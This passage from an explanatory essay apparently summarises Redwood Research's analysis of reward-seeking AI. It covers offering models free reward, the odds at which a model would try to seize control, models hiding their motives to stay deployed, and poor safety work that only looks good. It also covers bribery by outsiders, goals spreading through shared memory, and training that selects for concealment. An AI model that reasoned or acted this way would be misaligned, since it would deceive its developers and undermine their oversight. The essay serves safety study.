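| Reward for the current task | Will probably take an honest offer of free reward, which exposes it | A very long task gives it time to seize control |
| Reward credited to a single action | Can do very little in one action | Many actions might cooperate and share the reward |
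| Influence over what the deployed AI does | May accept a harmless role in exchange for honesty | Hides its motives so that developers keep using it |

Developers could offer a model free reward by truthfully giving it full control over its own score in an isolated system. A model that wants reward for its current task has little reason to refuse if it believes them. One that wants influence would refuse, because accepting might stop developers from deploying it.

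If developers know that a model has a preference that is easy to satisfy, they could satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes guaranteeing the model nearly the full reward as long as nobody catches it acting dangerously, with a small bonus for good work. Suppose the guarantee is worth 99% of the best reward the model could get by taking control, and the model puts the probability that developers will keep their promise at 90%. Trying to take control is then the better option only if its chance of success is above about 89%. If the model puts that probability at 45% instead, the threshold falls to about 45%.

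Redwood compares satisfying a model's desire for reward to feeding a hungry dog, which can then think about something other than food. This might help with research that nobody can check closely, if the model otherwise wants to be helpful. But if a model's motives are 90% a desire for reward and 10% a desire for power, satisfying the desire for reward could leave the desire for power as its main motive. Developers would also have to find out what the model wants. When the writer explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered to pay it with donations to charity, it generally denied having hidden preferences of this kind.

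The most immediate danger Redwood describes is poor work that looks good. A reward-seeker tries hard only where someone might check, and safety research is harder to check than research that makes models more capable. Developers could rely on convincing but faulty safety work while they build much stronger systems, which could end badly even if no AI seizes power.

Reward-seekers may also be easy to bribe. An outsider or another AI could promise them reward for turning against their developers. Their motives might also change during use if one copy came to pursue a long-term goal and spread it to others through shared notes or memory.

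Visible misbehavior helps only if developers respond well to it. If they keep training against each fault they catch, they may select models that hide their faults better, or that aim for influence even if it comes later. Redwood thinks competition could push companies into doing this even when they know their models are misaligned.

Redwood's conclusion about much more powerful AI is close to Wentworth's. A model that aims only for a good score may still decide that controlling the people who give the scores is the most reliable way to get one. Redwood is unsure whether models that capable would still seek reward, but if they did, it doesn't expect rewards that are easy to provide to keep them under control indefinitely.
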